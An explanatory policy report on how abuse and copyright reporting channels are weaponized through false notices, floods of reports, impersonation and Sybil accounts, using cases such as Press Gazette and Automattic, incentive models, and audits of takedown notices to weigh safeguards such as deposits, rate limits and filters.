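# Designing AI incident and abuse reporting channels that resist weaponization

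## How reporting channels work and how they are abused

A reporting channel lets people tell the operator of an online service or AI system that something on it is harmful, unlawful or faulty. Examples include the report button beside a social media post and the legal form a photographer fills in when a website copies her picture. Since image generators and chatbots came into wide use, people have also used these channels to report synthetic nudes, faked speeches and dangerous answers. Each report involves a sender, a target whose content or system the report concerns, and an operator who decides how to respond. The operator usually knows less about the facts than the sender does, which makes weaponization possible. Weaponization is the use of a channel to harm the target, or to disable the channel itself, when there is no real problem to correct.

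Two reports from the first months of 2026 show how hard it can be for operators to tell valid reports from false ones. Around the start of the year, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of women and children without their consent. One of the women, Ashley St. Clair, reported images of her to the social network X, which removed some and replied that others broke no guideline, according to *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. A few months later, somebody using the name "US Hub" sent Google a copyright notice against an investigation in Press Gazette, a British publication about journalism, into a company that buys news sites and fills them with AI-written articles and gambling links. The notice accused Press Gazette of copying "our entire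 content word for word" and cited an unrelated article in The Verge as the original. Google removed the investigation from its search results within days of publication, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026).

Two such reports look much the same to the operator. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, is a US law that gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing intimate images at the depicted person's request (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the person did not consent, and contact details. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the platform need not verify the claim or the claimant's identity. A copyright notice contains nearly the same items, plus a pointer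 to the original work.

That pointer made the false notice the easier of the two to check. Anyone who opened both articles would have seen that one did not copy the other, whereas a reviewer cannot tell from an image whether the person in it consented. Yet copyright reports have led to faster removal, at least on X. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nudes of invented people on X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks. The test covered one platform and ten accounts, and it predates the new law, so it is a poor guide to how X treats victims today. It is still good evidence that the choice of reporting form can determine whether the same kind of content is removed.

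### From intake to appeal

Intake, the first stage of reporting, puts the burden on the sender. A victim of intimate-image abuse does most of the work before she reaches the form. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues describe how she first has to learn that the images exist, from a search, a friend, a stranger or a paid scanning service, and then has to look through each website for a way to complain. To use the copyright route, she must give her full name and address and own the copyright, which normally means that she took the picture. Public figures also face this burden. John Mearsheimer, an American academic impersonated in hundreds of deepfake videos, had to have his office file a separate request for every video, which took a dedicated employee (eNCA, 2026). Somebody who wants to send a false report doesn't have to search for images or cope with distress, and can have a language model write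 the complaint.

Triage takes resources, so large services automate much of it. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) describes systems that select the riskiest copyright notices for human review, most often those sent by individuals. A triage mistake can settle a case before anyone reviews it. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted a reportedly AI-generated video of a woman with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's detection system flagged the video the next day but did not send it to human review. Two users then reported it, and it stayed up. One of them appealed to Meta, which did not review the appeal, and then to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions.

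The decision takes a reviewer's time and may also carry legal risk. In copyright, a host that wrongly leaves something up can face an expensive lawsuit, while one that wrongly removes it mostly faces an annoyed user. *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), the World Intermediary Liability Map's summary of interviews with 29 online services, reports that small hosts whose staff read every notice said they still removed content when unsure of the claim.

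When a platform acts on a report, the target may lose more than the reported item. In the test on X, the platform temporarily suspended all five accounts that had received copyright complaints and did nothing to the five accused of posting non-consensual nudity. Meta warns that it closes the accounts of repeat infringers "when appropriate", so a run of false notices can threaten a whole business page.

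Next the operator notifies the target, and in a well-run channel the sender as well. A message takes little effort to send, and without one, senders are left to check the outcome themselves. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who flag social media posts. YouTube thanked them in a pop-up and then told them nothing more, while Facebook kept a page where they could follow each flag. Several participants had started going back to check the posts themselves. For intimate images, US Federal Trade Commission guidance, as summarised by Inside Privacy, now recommends that platforms give each removal request a tracking number and explain any decision to leave the image up.

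The last stage is appeal, mostly by the target, who has to argue for restoring content that is already gone. A sender whose true report failed may also appeal, as the Instagram user did.

### Four kinds of channel

The most common channel is the flag, a short complaint that content breaks a service's rules. Flagging takes a few taps, and the target does not learn who did it. The operator learns little more than where the content is and roughly what the complaint is about. Few of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed consulted the rules before flagging; most followed their conscience and then picked the closest category in the menu.

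Legal notices contain more information and carry more force, because they put a duty or a risk on the service that receives them. They can be easy to send. On its *US Take It Down Act* page, X offers a form that people without an X account can use, and promises to remove violating images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Flaw reports and incident reports concern an AI system more than a piece of content. An incident report records harm that has happened or, under some definitions, nearly happened. For example, the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the Mearsheimer deepfakes under the title *US Academic Targeted by AI-Generated Deepfake Videos* (2026). It classes the case as an incident because the videos damaged a real person's reputation and spread misinformation. A flaw report on the same subject might describe how to make a video generator imitate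 a living person, whether or not anyone had done it. Neither kind of report takes anything offline, but both can tie a harm to a company's product, which gives a rival reason to want a false one on file.

AI chatbots have feedback buttons under their answers, usually a thumbs up and a thumbs down with room for a comment. The user rates an output that perhaps nobody else will see. There is no uploader to notify, and the user seldom gets a reply. The developer can study the ratings in bulk or train later models on them, so a campaign of false ratings would aim to change the model's future behaviour rather than any single answer.

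### The bargain in US copyright law

Most of what researchers know about false reports comes from copyright takedown notices sent under Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US passed in 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls Section 512 a "grand bargain". A host does not have to monitor its service for infringement, and it avoids most liability for infringement by its users. In return, it must remove material "expeditiously" once the copyright owner properly notifies it.

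A teaching example from Saylor Academy illustrates the procedure with one song. Bob, acting for the copyright holder, tells the host where Alice has put the song, states his good-faith belief that the copy is unlawful, swears that he is authorized to act for the holder, and signs. The host takes the song down and tells Alice. She may accept the removal or send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that she believes it was a mistake. Unless Bob sues, the host must restore the song between ten and fourteen business days after the counter-notice, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*.

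The host is protected from liability at every step if it follows the procedure, and it never has to work out who is right. Alice's counter-notice must contain her name, address and telephone number, and her consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. This is a nuisance for a musician, but it may be too risky for an anonymous critic of somebody dangerous. The sender of a false notice may also need the material offline for only two weeks, since most people read a news story in its first days. Many of the services interviewed for the 2016 research had never received a counter-notice, which could mean either that most notices are correct or that most targets give up.

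Most of the evidence comes from copyright because its reporting system is old, very large and unusually well documented. Erickson and Kretschmer call it a de facto global standard. By June 2021 Google had received more than five billion copyright requests to delist pages, and it handled them under DMCA formalities wherever they came from. Since 2002 the archive Lumen has collected notices that companies share with it, and many studies use it. It covers only a limited number of large American companies. A notice's inclusion in the archive doesn't show that it was valid or, as Search Engine Journal notes, that the platform acted on it.

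Two features of copyright law limit how far this evidence applies to AI outputs. Hosts risk liability if they leave reported material up, so studies of the DMCA mostly find operators accepting reports too readily. An operator that faces no penalty for ignoring reports may instead fail to act on valid ones, as X did with the nudity reports in 2024. The DMCA process is also designed for a fixed item at a known address, posted by a person who can object. A chatbot's answer may exist only in one private conversation and may change when someone repeats the question. The operator then has nothing to take down and no uploader to hear from, and any remedy would be a change to the model that affects every user.

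### What each form of abuse exploits

Flooding a channel with reports exploits the operator's limited time to review them. Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, by Karaganis and Urban's count. Rights holders caused that rise by using automated tools to pursue piracy, without intending to disrupt the system. But small legal teams at other services could no longer vet the notices they received, and because ignoring a valid one risked heavy penalties, their safest course was to remove everything reported. A flood of notices can therefore get content removed even if none of them would convince a careful reader. Where operators face no liability for ignoring reports, a flood is more likely to leave genuine ones unread.

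False ownership claims work because copyright arises without registration, so hosts have no complete register to check. The notice against Press Gazette was one such claim. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* reports that the news outlet Monitori lost its Facebook page to another, days after losing its YouTube channel, and that both were later restored. People whose real grievance is something else, such as an insult or an embarrassing fact, also file copyright complaints because such complaints get content removed.

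Impersonation relies on operators not checking who is filing a report. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a Florida lawsuit in which a publisher of dog photo books alleges that a rival hired a contractor to file takedown notices in the publisher's own name. Without such checks, abusers can also use an invented identity. Reporters trying to trace the claimant in the Monitori case found neither the name nor the email address in public records.

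Senders who expect a check may fabricate evidence to pass it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Clean Slate* (2023) mentions the back-dated article technique, in which the sender copies the target's article to another website, gives the copy an earlier date and presents it as the original. Back-dating defeats the comparison that would have exposed the notice against Press Gazette. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) gives a target's account of copied text and of complaints from companies that do not exist.

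Groups can abuse flagging when an operator treats the number of flags as a sign of how bad the content is. Zhang and colleagues cite research on Chinese celebrity fans who organised in public to report posts critical of their idols, and one of their interviewees had friends who lost accounts after hostile groups reported them for spam. They also cite Taylor Swift fans who acted together to report a real harm, non-consensual pornographic deepfakes of her on X. Coordination alone is therefore weak evidence of abuse, and an operator that discounts every burst of similar flags will sometimes discount some of the most justified reports.

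Careless automated reports involve no malice, so they are not weaponization, but the target loses the same content either way. The 2016 research found that rights holders for the singer Usher had targeted a site hosting "The Fall of the House of Usher". Reporting channels are vulnerable to such mistakes because senders face no consequences for them, and penalties for lying do not apply when the sender has not lied.

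### Three errors that trade off

An operator can act on a false report, miss a true one, or deter an honest person from reporting. The Press Gazette removal is an example of acting on a false report, and Meta appears to have missed true reports when it handled the Instagram complaints. These two kinds of error leave a record that somebody can examine later, but deterrence leaves almost no record because the report never arrives, so researchers have to ask people about it.

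In the survey for *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025), people who had not reported abuse mostly thought it too minor (20) or were used to it (15), but nine did not know they could report it and seven did not report because they could not do so anonymously. One respondent feared being banned for reporting in the wrong way. Other participants had stopped reporting after earlier reports went badly, so a platform that misses true reports receives fewer honest ones later. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 victims of intimate-image abuse for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025) and found the reporting process hostile, opaque and ineffective, with forms too narrow for what had happened to the victims. Both studies relied on small groups of people who chose to take part, so they show that these reasons exist but give little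 indication of how common each one is.

Most simple remedies reduce one error by increasing another. If the operator removes content before reviewing the report, victims get relief within hours, but anyone who wants a news story taken down can also get it removed that quickly. Reviewing every report first protects the story but lets intimate images spread while the reports wait in the queue. Identity checks would stop some impersonators but also deter people who fear that their abuser will find out. Even a longer form burdens victims more than false reporters, because victims have to relive the abuse to complete it, while false reporters can now have a language model answer the extra questions.

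## What theory predicts about false reports

The simplest model of false reporting compares what a sender expects to gain with what the report is likely to cost. Let p be the chance that the operator removes the target's content, B the benefit of removal to the sender, c the cost of filing, q the chance of a penalty and F its size. A false report pays when

pB > c + qF

Suppose a business would gain $500 if an unflattering article disappeared, and a false notice has a 20% chance of working. The expected gain is $100. If a human assistant needs $80 worth of time to prepare a plausible notice, a $5,000 penalty deters the business once the chance of incurring it exceeds 0.4%. If a language model writes the notice for a few cents, that chance has to exceed about 2%. AI may also make false notices more convincing. If their chance of working rose to 60%, the threshold would be about 6%.

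When filing costs almost nothing and false reports go unpunished, even a tiny chance of success makes them worth filing. At one cent per notice, the business would profit from sending notices that work one time in 10,000. A low success rate therefore won't deter false reports, though it does limit the damage they do. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) applies this reasoning to tips about companies that break AI rules. Existing whistleblower offices already sift through tens of thousands of unhelpful tips a year, and companies' behaviour depends on how often false tips succeed. If they succeed often enough, companies will expect fines whether or not they comply. That argument is sound, but it assumes that offices have the resources to sift through the tips they receive, and a flood of false ones can exceed those resources.

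Honest senders face the same inequality with different numbers. A woman reporting a fake nude of herself may see a 1% chance that somebody wrongly decides she lied. A $5,000 penalty then adds $50 to her expected cost, and probably feels like more if she doesn't have $5,000. She may still file because she badly wants the image removed. A bystander who notices a deepfake of a stranger gains almost nothing from reporting it, so even a small risk of a penalty can stop him. Doubling F doubles the expected penalty for liars and honest people alike. To deter only liars, the operator has to investigate reports well enough to make the penalty much more likely after a false report than after a true one.

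Many false reports come from people who believe what they file but haven't checked it. In a law dissertation, *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, Huang (2023) gives an example with two copyright owners. Each suspected copy has a 60% chance of infringing. A real infringement costs one owner $100 and the other $20, while a lawful item is worth $62.50 on average to its uploader and the platform. An owner can pay $1 for a check that identifies 10% of the lawful items, $3 for one that identifies 25%, or $8 for one that identifies 40%.

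If the law asks only for good faith, which Huang equates with the $1 check, both owners file. The smaller owner expects to gain $12 per notice while imposing an average of $22.50 in wrongful removals on other people. After the check, 37.5% of the items in the notices are still lawful, although neither owner has lied. Under a negligence rule that required the $3 check, the smaller owner would pay for the check and keep filing. Strict liability would make senders pay for every wrongful removal, however careful they were. It would stop the smaller owner's notices, because the cheapest mix of checking and damages costs $21.75, and it would lead the larger owner to choose the $3 check. But strict liability works only if targets sue.

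### Why operators remove and targets stay quiet

An operator that receives a doubtful notice also weighs the liability L for leaving unlawful content up against the loss W from removing lawful content. If u is the chance that the content is unlawful, removal has the lower expected cost when uL > (1 − u)W. If L is $10,000 and W is $10 of advertising revenue, removal is cheaper for anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unlawful.

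Closer review doesn't necessarily pay either. In Huang's example, the platform receives a fifth of the value of what its users upload. An $8 check on a lawful item worth $100 would cut the expected loss to everyone from $40 to $24, but the platform's own share of that loss would fall only from $8 to $4.80. That saving is less than the cost of the check, so the platform skips it. Refusing the notice would expose the platform to $36 in expected liability, so it removes the item. Fiala and Husovec, in *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process*, add that review helps with notices that are probably right or probably wrong, but leaves the operator exposed on those that are about as likely to be right as wrong.

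When L is zero, even a W of $10 is a reason to leave the content up. But operators also worry about advertisers and bad press, which the formula omits.

A target should appeal when the chance of restoration, multiplied by what the content is still worth, exceeds the cost and legal risk of appealing. If a video would earn its maker another $30 and has an even chance of being restored, an appeal is worth $15. A 0.1% chance of provoking a lawsuit that costs $20,000 to defend outweighs that, because its expected cost is $20. Fiala and Husovec also suggest that creators assume the platform and the complainant know the law better than they do, or expect the platform to refuse whatever they write.

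In Fiala and Husovec's model, which they later tested in a laboratory, these choices lead to a single equilibrium in which the platform removes too much and creators do not complain. Their silence also helps the next false sender, because the target is often the only person with both the knowledge and the motive to expose a false notice. When targets give up, p stays high and q stays low. Fiala and Husovec propose an independent dispute body that creators could appeal to for a moderate fee. If the creator won, the platform would refund the fee and pay the body's costs, and it would be safe from liability if it followed the ruling. This raises W, the platform's loss from a wrongful removal, but does not change the sender's incentives.

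### The arithmetic of a flood

An attacker who wants to disable a channel doesn't need any single report to succeed. For example, an operator might receive 10,000 reports a month, 30% of them valid, and spend five minutes on each. The attacker could then add 40,000 false ones.

| | Reports to review | Valid reports among them | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 833 |
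| Month with the flood | 50,000 | 3,000 | 6% | 4,167 |
| Flood after a filter | 7,550 | 2,850 | 38% | 629 |

A rise of this size is plausible. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a 334% increase in three weeks at Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. At one cent per report, the attacker spends $400, while the operator spends an extra $100,000 on reviewers at $30 an hour. If the operator can't hire more reviewers and the existing ones pick reports at random, they will reach about 600 of the 3,000 valid reports.

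The filter in the last row passes 95% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones. It reduces the workload below that of an ordinary month, but leaves 150 valid reports unread. Those 150 are unlikely to be a random sample. A filter that relies on clear writing and complete details would tend to reject reports from people who wrote in distress or in a second language, and to pass well-written fakes.

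The attacker can respond by sending more reports or writing better ones. Bringing the filtered workload back up to 10,000 reports would take 71,500 invalid reports in total, which would cost the attacker only a few hundred dollars more. If better writing raised the share of invalid reports that pass the filter from 10% to 30%, the original flood would leave 16,950 reports to review, 17% of them valid. The operator therefore needs to know how the filter performs against people trying to beat it, which it can't learn from last month's reports.

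### One person with many accounts

An operator that ranks content by its number of flags assumes that each account belongs to a different person. Somebody who runs 200 accounts can outvote 150 real complainants, or make a harmless post look like an emergency. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority verifies identities or the participants meet unrealistic conditions, such as having equal resources. Language models make the extra accounts more useful because they can word each complaint differently, which gets the complaints past a check for copied text.

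Letting accounts vouch for one another doesn't solve the problem by itself. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). A symmetric function scores accounts only by the pattern of ratings among them and gives no account special status, so an attacker can copy the whole pattern with fake accounts that praise each other, and the copies will score as well as the originals. Some asymmetric functions resist this attack, such as SybilRank, which spreads trust outward from accounts already known to be honest and assumes that fake accounts have few links to real users. But a victim who opens an account only to report an image may also get a low score, because that account has few links as well.

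Past behaviour is a poor guide when people can easily change identities. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved on to other groups with other stories. In the paper's mathematical model, strangers meet repeatedly and choose whether to cooperate or take advantage. If a few of them are malicious, or if people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement sustains much more cooperation than one in which every newcomer must accept bad treatment at first. For a reporting channel, that would mean giving little weight to a sender's early reports. But someone may need to report an intimate image only once in her life, and the channel would give that report little weight.

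Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person a single identifier for each online setting, which nobody can link to the person's real name. A sender could then stay anonymous but couldn't escape a bad record. The scheme needs a certifying body that everyone trusts to check people once and keep their identities secret. An attacker might still rent other people's identifiers, and if the operator wrongly marked an honest sender as a liar, that sender could never start again.

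### Deposits, rate limits and track records

A deposit can penalize false reports without involving a court. If the sender forfeits a deposit D whenever the operator rejects the report, a false report with a 20% chance of success, a $500 benefit and no filing cost becomes unprofitable once D exceeds $125. At that deposit, an honest sender with a 90% chance of acceptance expects to forfeit $12.50, and one whose case is hard to prove, with a 50% chance, expects to forfeit $62.50. Both need $125 to file. A company with $50,000 at stake would be willing to risk a deposit of up to $12,500, and a deposit large enough to deter it would exclude nearly every victim. Refunding deposits for honest mistakes helps genuine senders, but it also gives liars a reason to claim they made one. An operator that keeps forfeited deposits earns money by rejecting reports.

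Non-refundable fees are worse for honest senders, who pay even when they are right. At $5 per notice, both copyright owners in Huang's example keep filing, and neither has a reason to check more carefully. At $25, the smaller owner stops filing, even against content whose removal would do more good than harm. At $100, the larger owner stops too, since a notice is worth only $60 to it. Huang would use a small fee only to supplement strict liability, and suggests that senders also state the most they would pay if they turned out to be wrong. The larger owner would name about $217 and the smaller about $31. The platform, which has a better idea of what the content is worth, would remove only items worth less than the stated amount. This is a clever way to combine what the two sides know, but it fails when senders invent an identity, because a court must be able to find them.

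*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models how people respond to other restrictions. Hackers in the model divide their time between finding possible flaws and checking whether the flaws are real. They earn a bounty for a valid report and face no penalty for an invalid one, so without further rules they spend no time checking and send everything they find, which the organisation must then pay to process.

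They compared a rate limit, a small deduction from hackers' pay for each invalid report, and an accuracy threshold that admits only hackers whose share of valid reports stays high enough. In an example where a fifth of discoveries were real and all the hackers were good at checking, the threshold at its best setting raised the organisation's net benefit by 70%, the rate limit by 55% and the deduction by 69%. When a second group who were worse at checking was added, the gains fell to 31% for the threshold, 13% for the rate limit and 52% for the deduction. The deduction's gain fell least because each hacker could check as much as was worthwhile for them, whereas the threshold held everyone to the same standard. In the sender's inequality, the deduction is a penalty with a very small F and a q close to one.

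The rate limit was also the easiest rule to set badly, and a badly set limit left the organisation worse off than having no rule. When bounties were low, none of the rules helped, and even the threshold and the deduction could drive hackers away. This matters for channels that take reports of harmful AI outputs, because most people who use them receive no bounty. The organisation therefore has no payment to deduct from, and reporters have little reason to stay if the rules irritate them.

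An attacker can get around a limit of one report per account per day by using more accounts. Sending 40,000 reports in a month would take about 1,330 accounts. But the limit would slow an honest sender with a lot to report, such as John Mearsheimer's office, which would have needed months to report hundreds of deepfake videos.

Giving more weight to senders with accurate records encourages careful reporting, but a patient attacker can build a good record from easy, true reports and then use it to get a false one believed. If the operator gives priority to anyone who is right 90% of the time, a sender with 90 correct reports of obvious spam can file ten false ones and still qualify. The accuracy score can also be wrong. If the operator counts every removal as a correct report, successful false reports improve the sender's score, and an operator that removes content too readily will end up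 trusting the people who exploit it most.

All these rules also keep out some honest reports. Oyama and colleagues try to estimate the effect of that loss with a model in which researchers and criminals race to find the same security flaws. Deposits, caps and demands for proof burden only the researchers, because criminals never file reports. In the main example, stricter rules shrink the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The company saves on triage but suffers more break-ins, so it benefits overall only if triage was expensive enough. Costlier break-ins raise that threshold. Each remaining researcher also wins the race more often, so a platform that tracks success rates per researcher would see an improvement even as protection got worse. Reporting channels for synthetic nudes have the same asymmetry, since a longer form burdens the person reporting the images but not the person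 making them.

The model probably undervalues stricter rules, because it includes no junk reports and so omits the benefit of deterring them. Oyama and colleagues found a threshold under all 14 sets of assumptions they tried, but its position varied greatly. In the main example, a company that could freely readjust its bounty never gained from stricter rules. They conclude that a filter aimed at worthless reports works better than a barrier that burdens everyone, provided the filter rarely rejects genuine reports.

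They also offer a test that an operator can run on its own records. A rule has certainly helped if the money it saved exceeds the number of valid reports lost multiplied by the harm from missing one. The filter in the flood example saves about 3,540 hours, or $106,000 at $30 an hour, and loses 150 valid reports, so it passes if missing a valid report does less than about $700 of harm. That seems safe to assume for a mislabelled advert but not for an intimate image. However, the test compares the filter with reading every report, which an operator with only 833 hours can't do. That operator would catch 2,850 valid reports with the filter and about 600 without it, so it should use the filter and look for another way to recover the 150.

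### What delay costs

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of slow removal in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. They used the records that platforms file under the EU's Digital Services Act to measure how long content classed as illegal stayed online before its removal in 2024. The average, estimated from a fitted curve, was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They then simulated about 10,000 linked accounts that posted and reshared messages, and removed the illegal messages after random delays with a chosen average.

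Removal cut the spread of illegal content by 95–100%, compared with no removal, when the average delay was below nine hours. When the delay averaged one day, removal cut views and people reached by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it made no real difference to the amount of illegal content in circulation. The exact hours are not very reliable, because the network came from Twitter users who shared news links and the delays came from platforms' own filings. The steep early drop in effectiveness is more believable, because posts get much of their attention soon after they appear.

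These delays run from posting to removal, and faster review can shorten only the part after a report. Most platforms say their median response time to a notice is under 24 hours, so Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone reports the content or the platform detects it. A rule that discourages people from reporting, or makes them hesitate for a few days, could therefore do as much damage as slow review.

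A flood of reports quickly delays decisions. If the operator in the earlier example had no filter and its reviewers took reports in order, the wait for a decision would grow by four days for every day the flood lasted. Somebody who reported an image six hours after the flood began would wait a day. By the twelfth day, the wait for a new report would be 48 days, and removing an image that late would achieve almost nothing.

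The simulation gives illegal and lawful posts the same appeal, so its results also apply to lawful posts that are falsely reported. A post removed within hours loses nearly all its audience. Truong and colleagues suggest immediately removing only obvious cases and showing the rest to fewer people until a reviewer has decided. That protects victims during the wait, but it also guarantees that every false report reduces a post's audience for a while. If a day of reduced visibility is worth $20 to a rival and a report costs a few cents, false reporting is profitable even if the reviewer always rejects the report.

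### The numbers that the models need

The right safeguard depends on an operator's own p, q and share of malicious senders, which none of these models can supply. The 40,000 false reports in the flood example could come from one saboteur or from thousands of people who trusted a chatbot's claim that something was illegal. A small charge for invalid reports might lead the careless majority to check before reporting, but the saboteur would simply open more accounts. The hackers in Laszka and colleagues' model are careless at worst, so its percentages are of little use for predicting what saboteurs would do. People with a grudge may not weigh gains and losses at all.

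An operator can estimate p by sending itself test reports, as researchers did on X. Measuring q is harder because it requires a count of all false reports, including undetected ones. If an operator penalises 50 senders out of 1,000 known false reports, it would estimate q at 5%, above the 2% that deterred the business with the unflattering article. But if another 9,000 false reports went undetected, q is actually 0.5%, and the business would still expect to gain from filing.

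## Audits of notices and platforms' own figures

Researchers and platforms have measured how many reports look wrong to a careful reader and how many the operator rejects, two quantities that the models do not specify. Neither gives the share of reports that are false, because a reviewer can doubt a valid notice and an operator can accept a false one.

### What outside reviewers found

In the early 2000s people still wrote and sent most takedown notices individually, so Urban and Quilter (2006) could read all 876 notices submitted to the Lumen archive between January 2002 and August 2005. Nearly 10% lacked something that the statute requires, according to the summary in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). Another 31% raised serious questions about the claim itself, either because the copying might have been fair use, the US doctrine that allows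 some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, or because copyright might not have protected the material at all.

By 2013 software was sending most notices, and Urban and colleagues audited a far larger archive. Between May and October of that year, Lumen collected 288,675 notices containing 108 million requests, because one notice can list hundreds of web addresses. The team drew 1,826 requests at random. Law students reviewed each one using a detailed handbook, while the researchers spot-checked their work and monitored its consistency. With a sample of that size, the results should be within about 2.3 percentage points of those from a review of the whole archive.

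About 4% of requests, or roughly 4.5 million across the archive, targeted material that clearly did not match the work it was supposed to copy. This is the closest the study comes to a measured error rate. A larger share, 28.4%, raised some substantive question. That share includes requests that may not have identified the work or the alleged copy clearly enough (about 15% of the sample) and requests that might have targeted fair use (about 7%). Some automated senders also kept reporting sites that had already shut down, which wastes an operator's time but takes no lawful content offline.

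The notices in the first sample came mostly from large rights holders and the firms they hire. More than two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent or file-search sites, and 95% came through a Google programme for trusted senders. To see how smaller senders behave, the team drew a second sample of 1,732 requests, all sent to Google Image Search. In this sample, individuals and small businesses mostly complained about pictures on social media, personal websites and blogs. The reviewers found 70.2% of these requests questionable, but one person had sent more than half of the sample, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid because they concerned something that copyright does not cover. Without them, the questionable share falls to 36.8%.

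An operator deciding how many reviewers to hire should plan for the higher figure, because the prolific sender's requests also need review. The lower figure better indicates how far the operator can trust an ordinary small sender. Image Search received only 0.03% of the requests in the archive, or about 32,500, so the prolific sender must have sent roughly 17,000 in six months. Urban and colleagues point out that the handful of busiest senders to Image Search could alone have swamped a small service.

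An earlier analysis by Seng, cited by Urban and colleagues, covered 539,558 notices that reached Lumen between 2001 and 2012 and gives some idea of whether vetting senders leads to better notices. Google's programme is for senders with a "proven track record of submitting accurate notices", but Seng found that Google complied with an average of 96.2% of members' requests, slightly below the 97.5% it reported for all senders. For three members the figure was below 86%. Google's decisions are not an independent test of accuracy, and the gap is small, but these figures provide no evidence that the trusted senders' notices were better than anyone else's.

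Seng also found that notices rose by 305% in 2011 and by 524% in 2012, with a steep jump in April 2012, soon after Congress dropped an anti-piracy bill that Google had opposed. The timing raised the question of whether rights holders were retaliating, but they told Urban and colleagues that they were only testing whether notices to search engines could limit piracy. Urban and colleagues concluded that the evidence pointed to both motives. If they are right, a flood of notices can be partly hostile even when most of them are valid, and an operator that checks only validity would miss the hostility.

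### Doubtful is not the same as false

An obvious criticism of the 2016 study is that its "questionable" category is very broad. It includes requests that identify a film poorly and point to a torrent site, even though the site may well have been offering the film. It also includes requests where a fair use defence is possible but might fail in court. The 28.4% therefore measures the share of requests that deserved a second look, not the share of senders who were wrong or dishonest.

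The sample is also narrow. Google received 99.4% of the notices, and its data exclude those sent to YouTube. Urban and colleagues say their findings "cannot be extrapolated to the entire world of notice sending". Google also helped fund the work through a gift to one of the institutions involved, although the researchers say no funder directed the study or saw the results before publication.

Other features of the method lower the figure. In 26% of the main sample, reviewers could not examine the reported material, often because it was already gone, and they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt. If all of those requests were flawed, the questionable share could be as high as 54%. Google also withheld duplicates and some of the notices it had rejected. The reviewers could judge a notice only by its contents and the material it pointed to, so a competent impersonator who claimed a real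 photograph in its real owner's name would have passed.

Counts of deliberate fraud are rarer. York University cites a Lumen project that identified 33,988 fraudulent attempts to have Google remove articles between June 2019 and January 2022. About 300 succeeded, and the other 99.2% failed. Google evidently catches most of the fraud that researchers can also recognise, but the count leaves out any that fooled both. A success rate of 0.8% is still high enough to make fraud worthwhile. A business that would gain $500 from the removal of an unflattering article gains an average of $4 per attempt, several hundred times the cost of writing the notice with a language model.

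### How one sender changed WordPress.com's figures

Automattic, which runs WordPress.com and Tumblr, has published its rejection rate for copyright notices since 2014. In the second half of 2025, it processed 2,431 notices to WordPress.com and rejected 86% of them entirely, according to TorrentFreak (2026), a news site that covers piracy and copyright.

A single firm, Enforcity, had sent about a third of the notices. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that Enforcity submitted 838 notices the company could not act on, and describes the firm's notices as AI-generated and aimed at content that did not exist. Steve Blythe, Automattic's head of policy and process, told TorrentFreak that the notices began around August 2025 and claimed to protect creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for sexual content. Some pointed to empty pages, and others to website searches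 prefilled with the sender's own keywords, which returned no results. Automattic's staff reviewed the notices by hand. They contacted Enforcity several times from September and received assurances, but hundreds more notices arrived in January 2026 before the notices stopped.

Enforcity blamed "technical or URL-structure factors" and said it was improving its AI's checks. It was also investigating whether some notices had been misattributed or sent without authorization, so the firm may not have sent all of them.

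Automattic suspects that such firms earn more by sending more reports, valid or not. Enforcity advertises subscriptions from $29 a month, so it does not appear to charge per notice. But it also advertises that it has helped remove more than 350 million infringements, and a total like that helps sell subscriptions. Some of the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed had a similar suspicion about firms that report to Google, whose public statistics let the firms display their totals. Urban and colleagues were not wholly convinced, since the firms sent reports to their clients anyway, but they agreed that public totals could attract new business.

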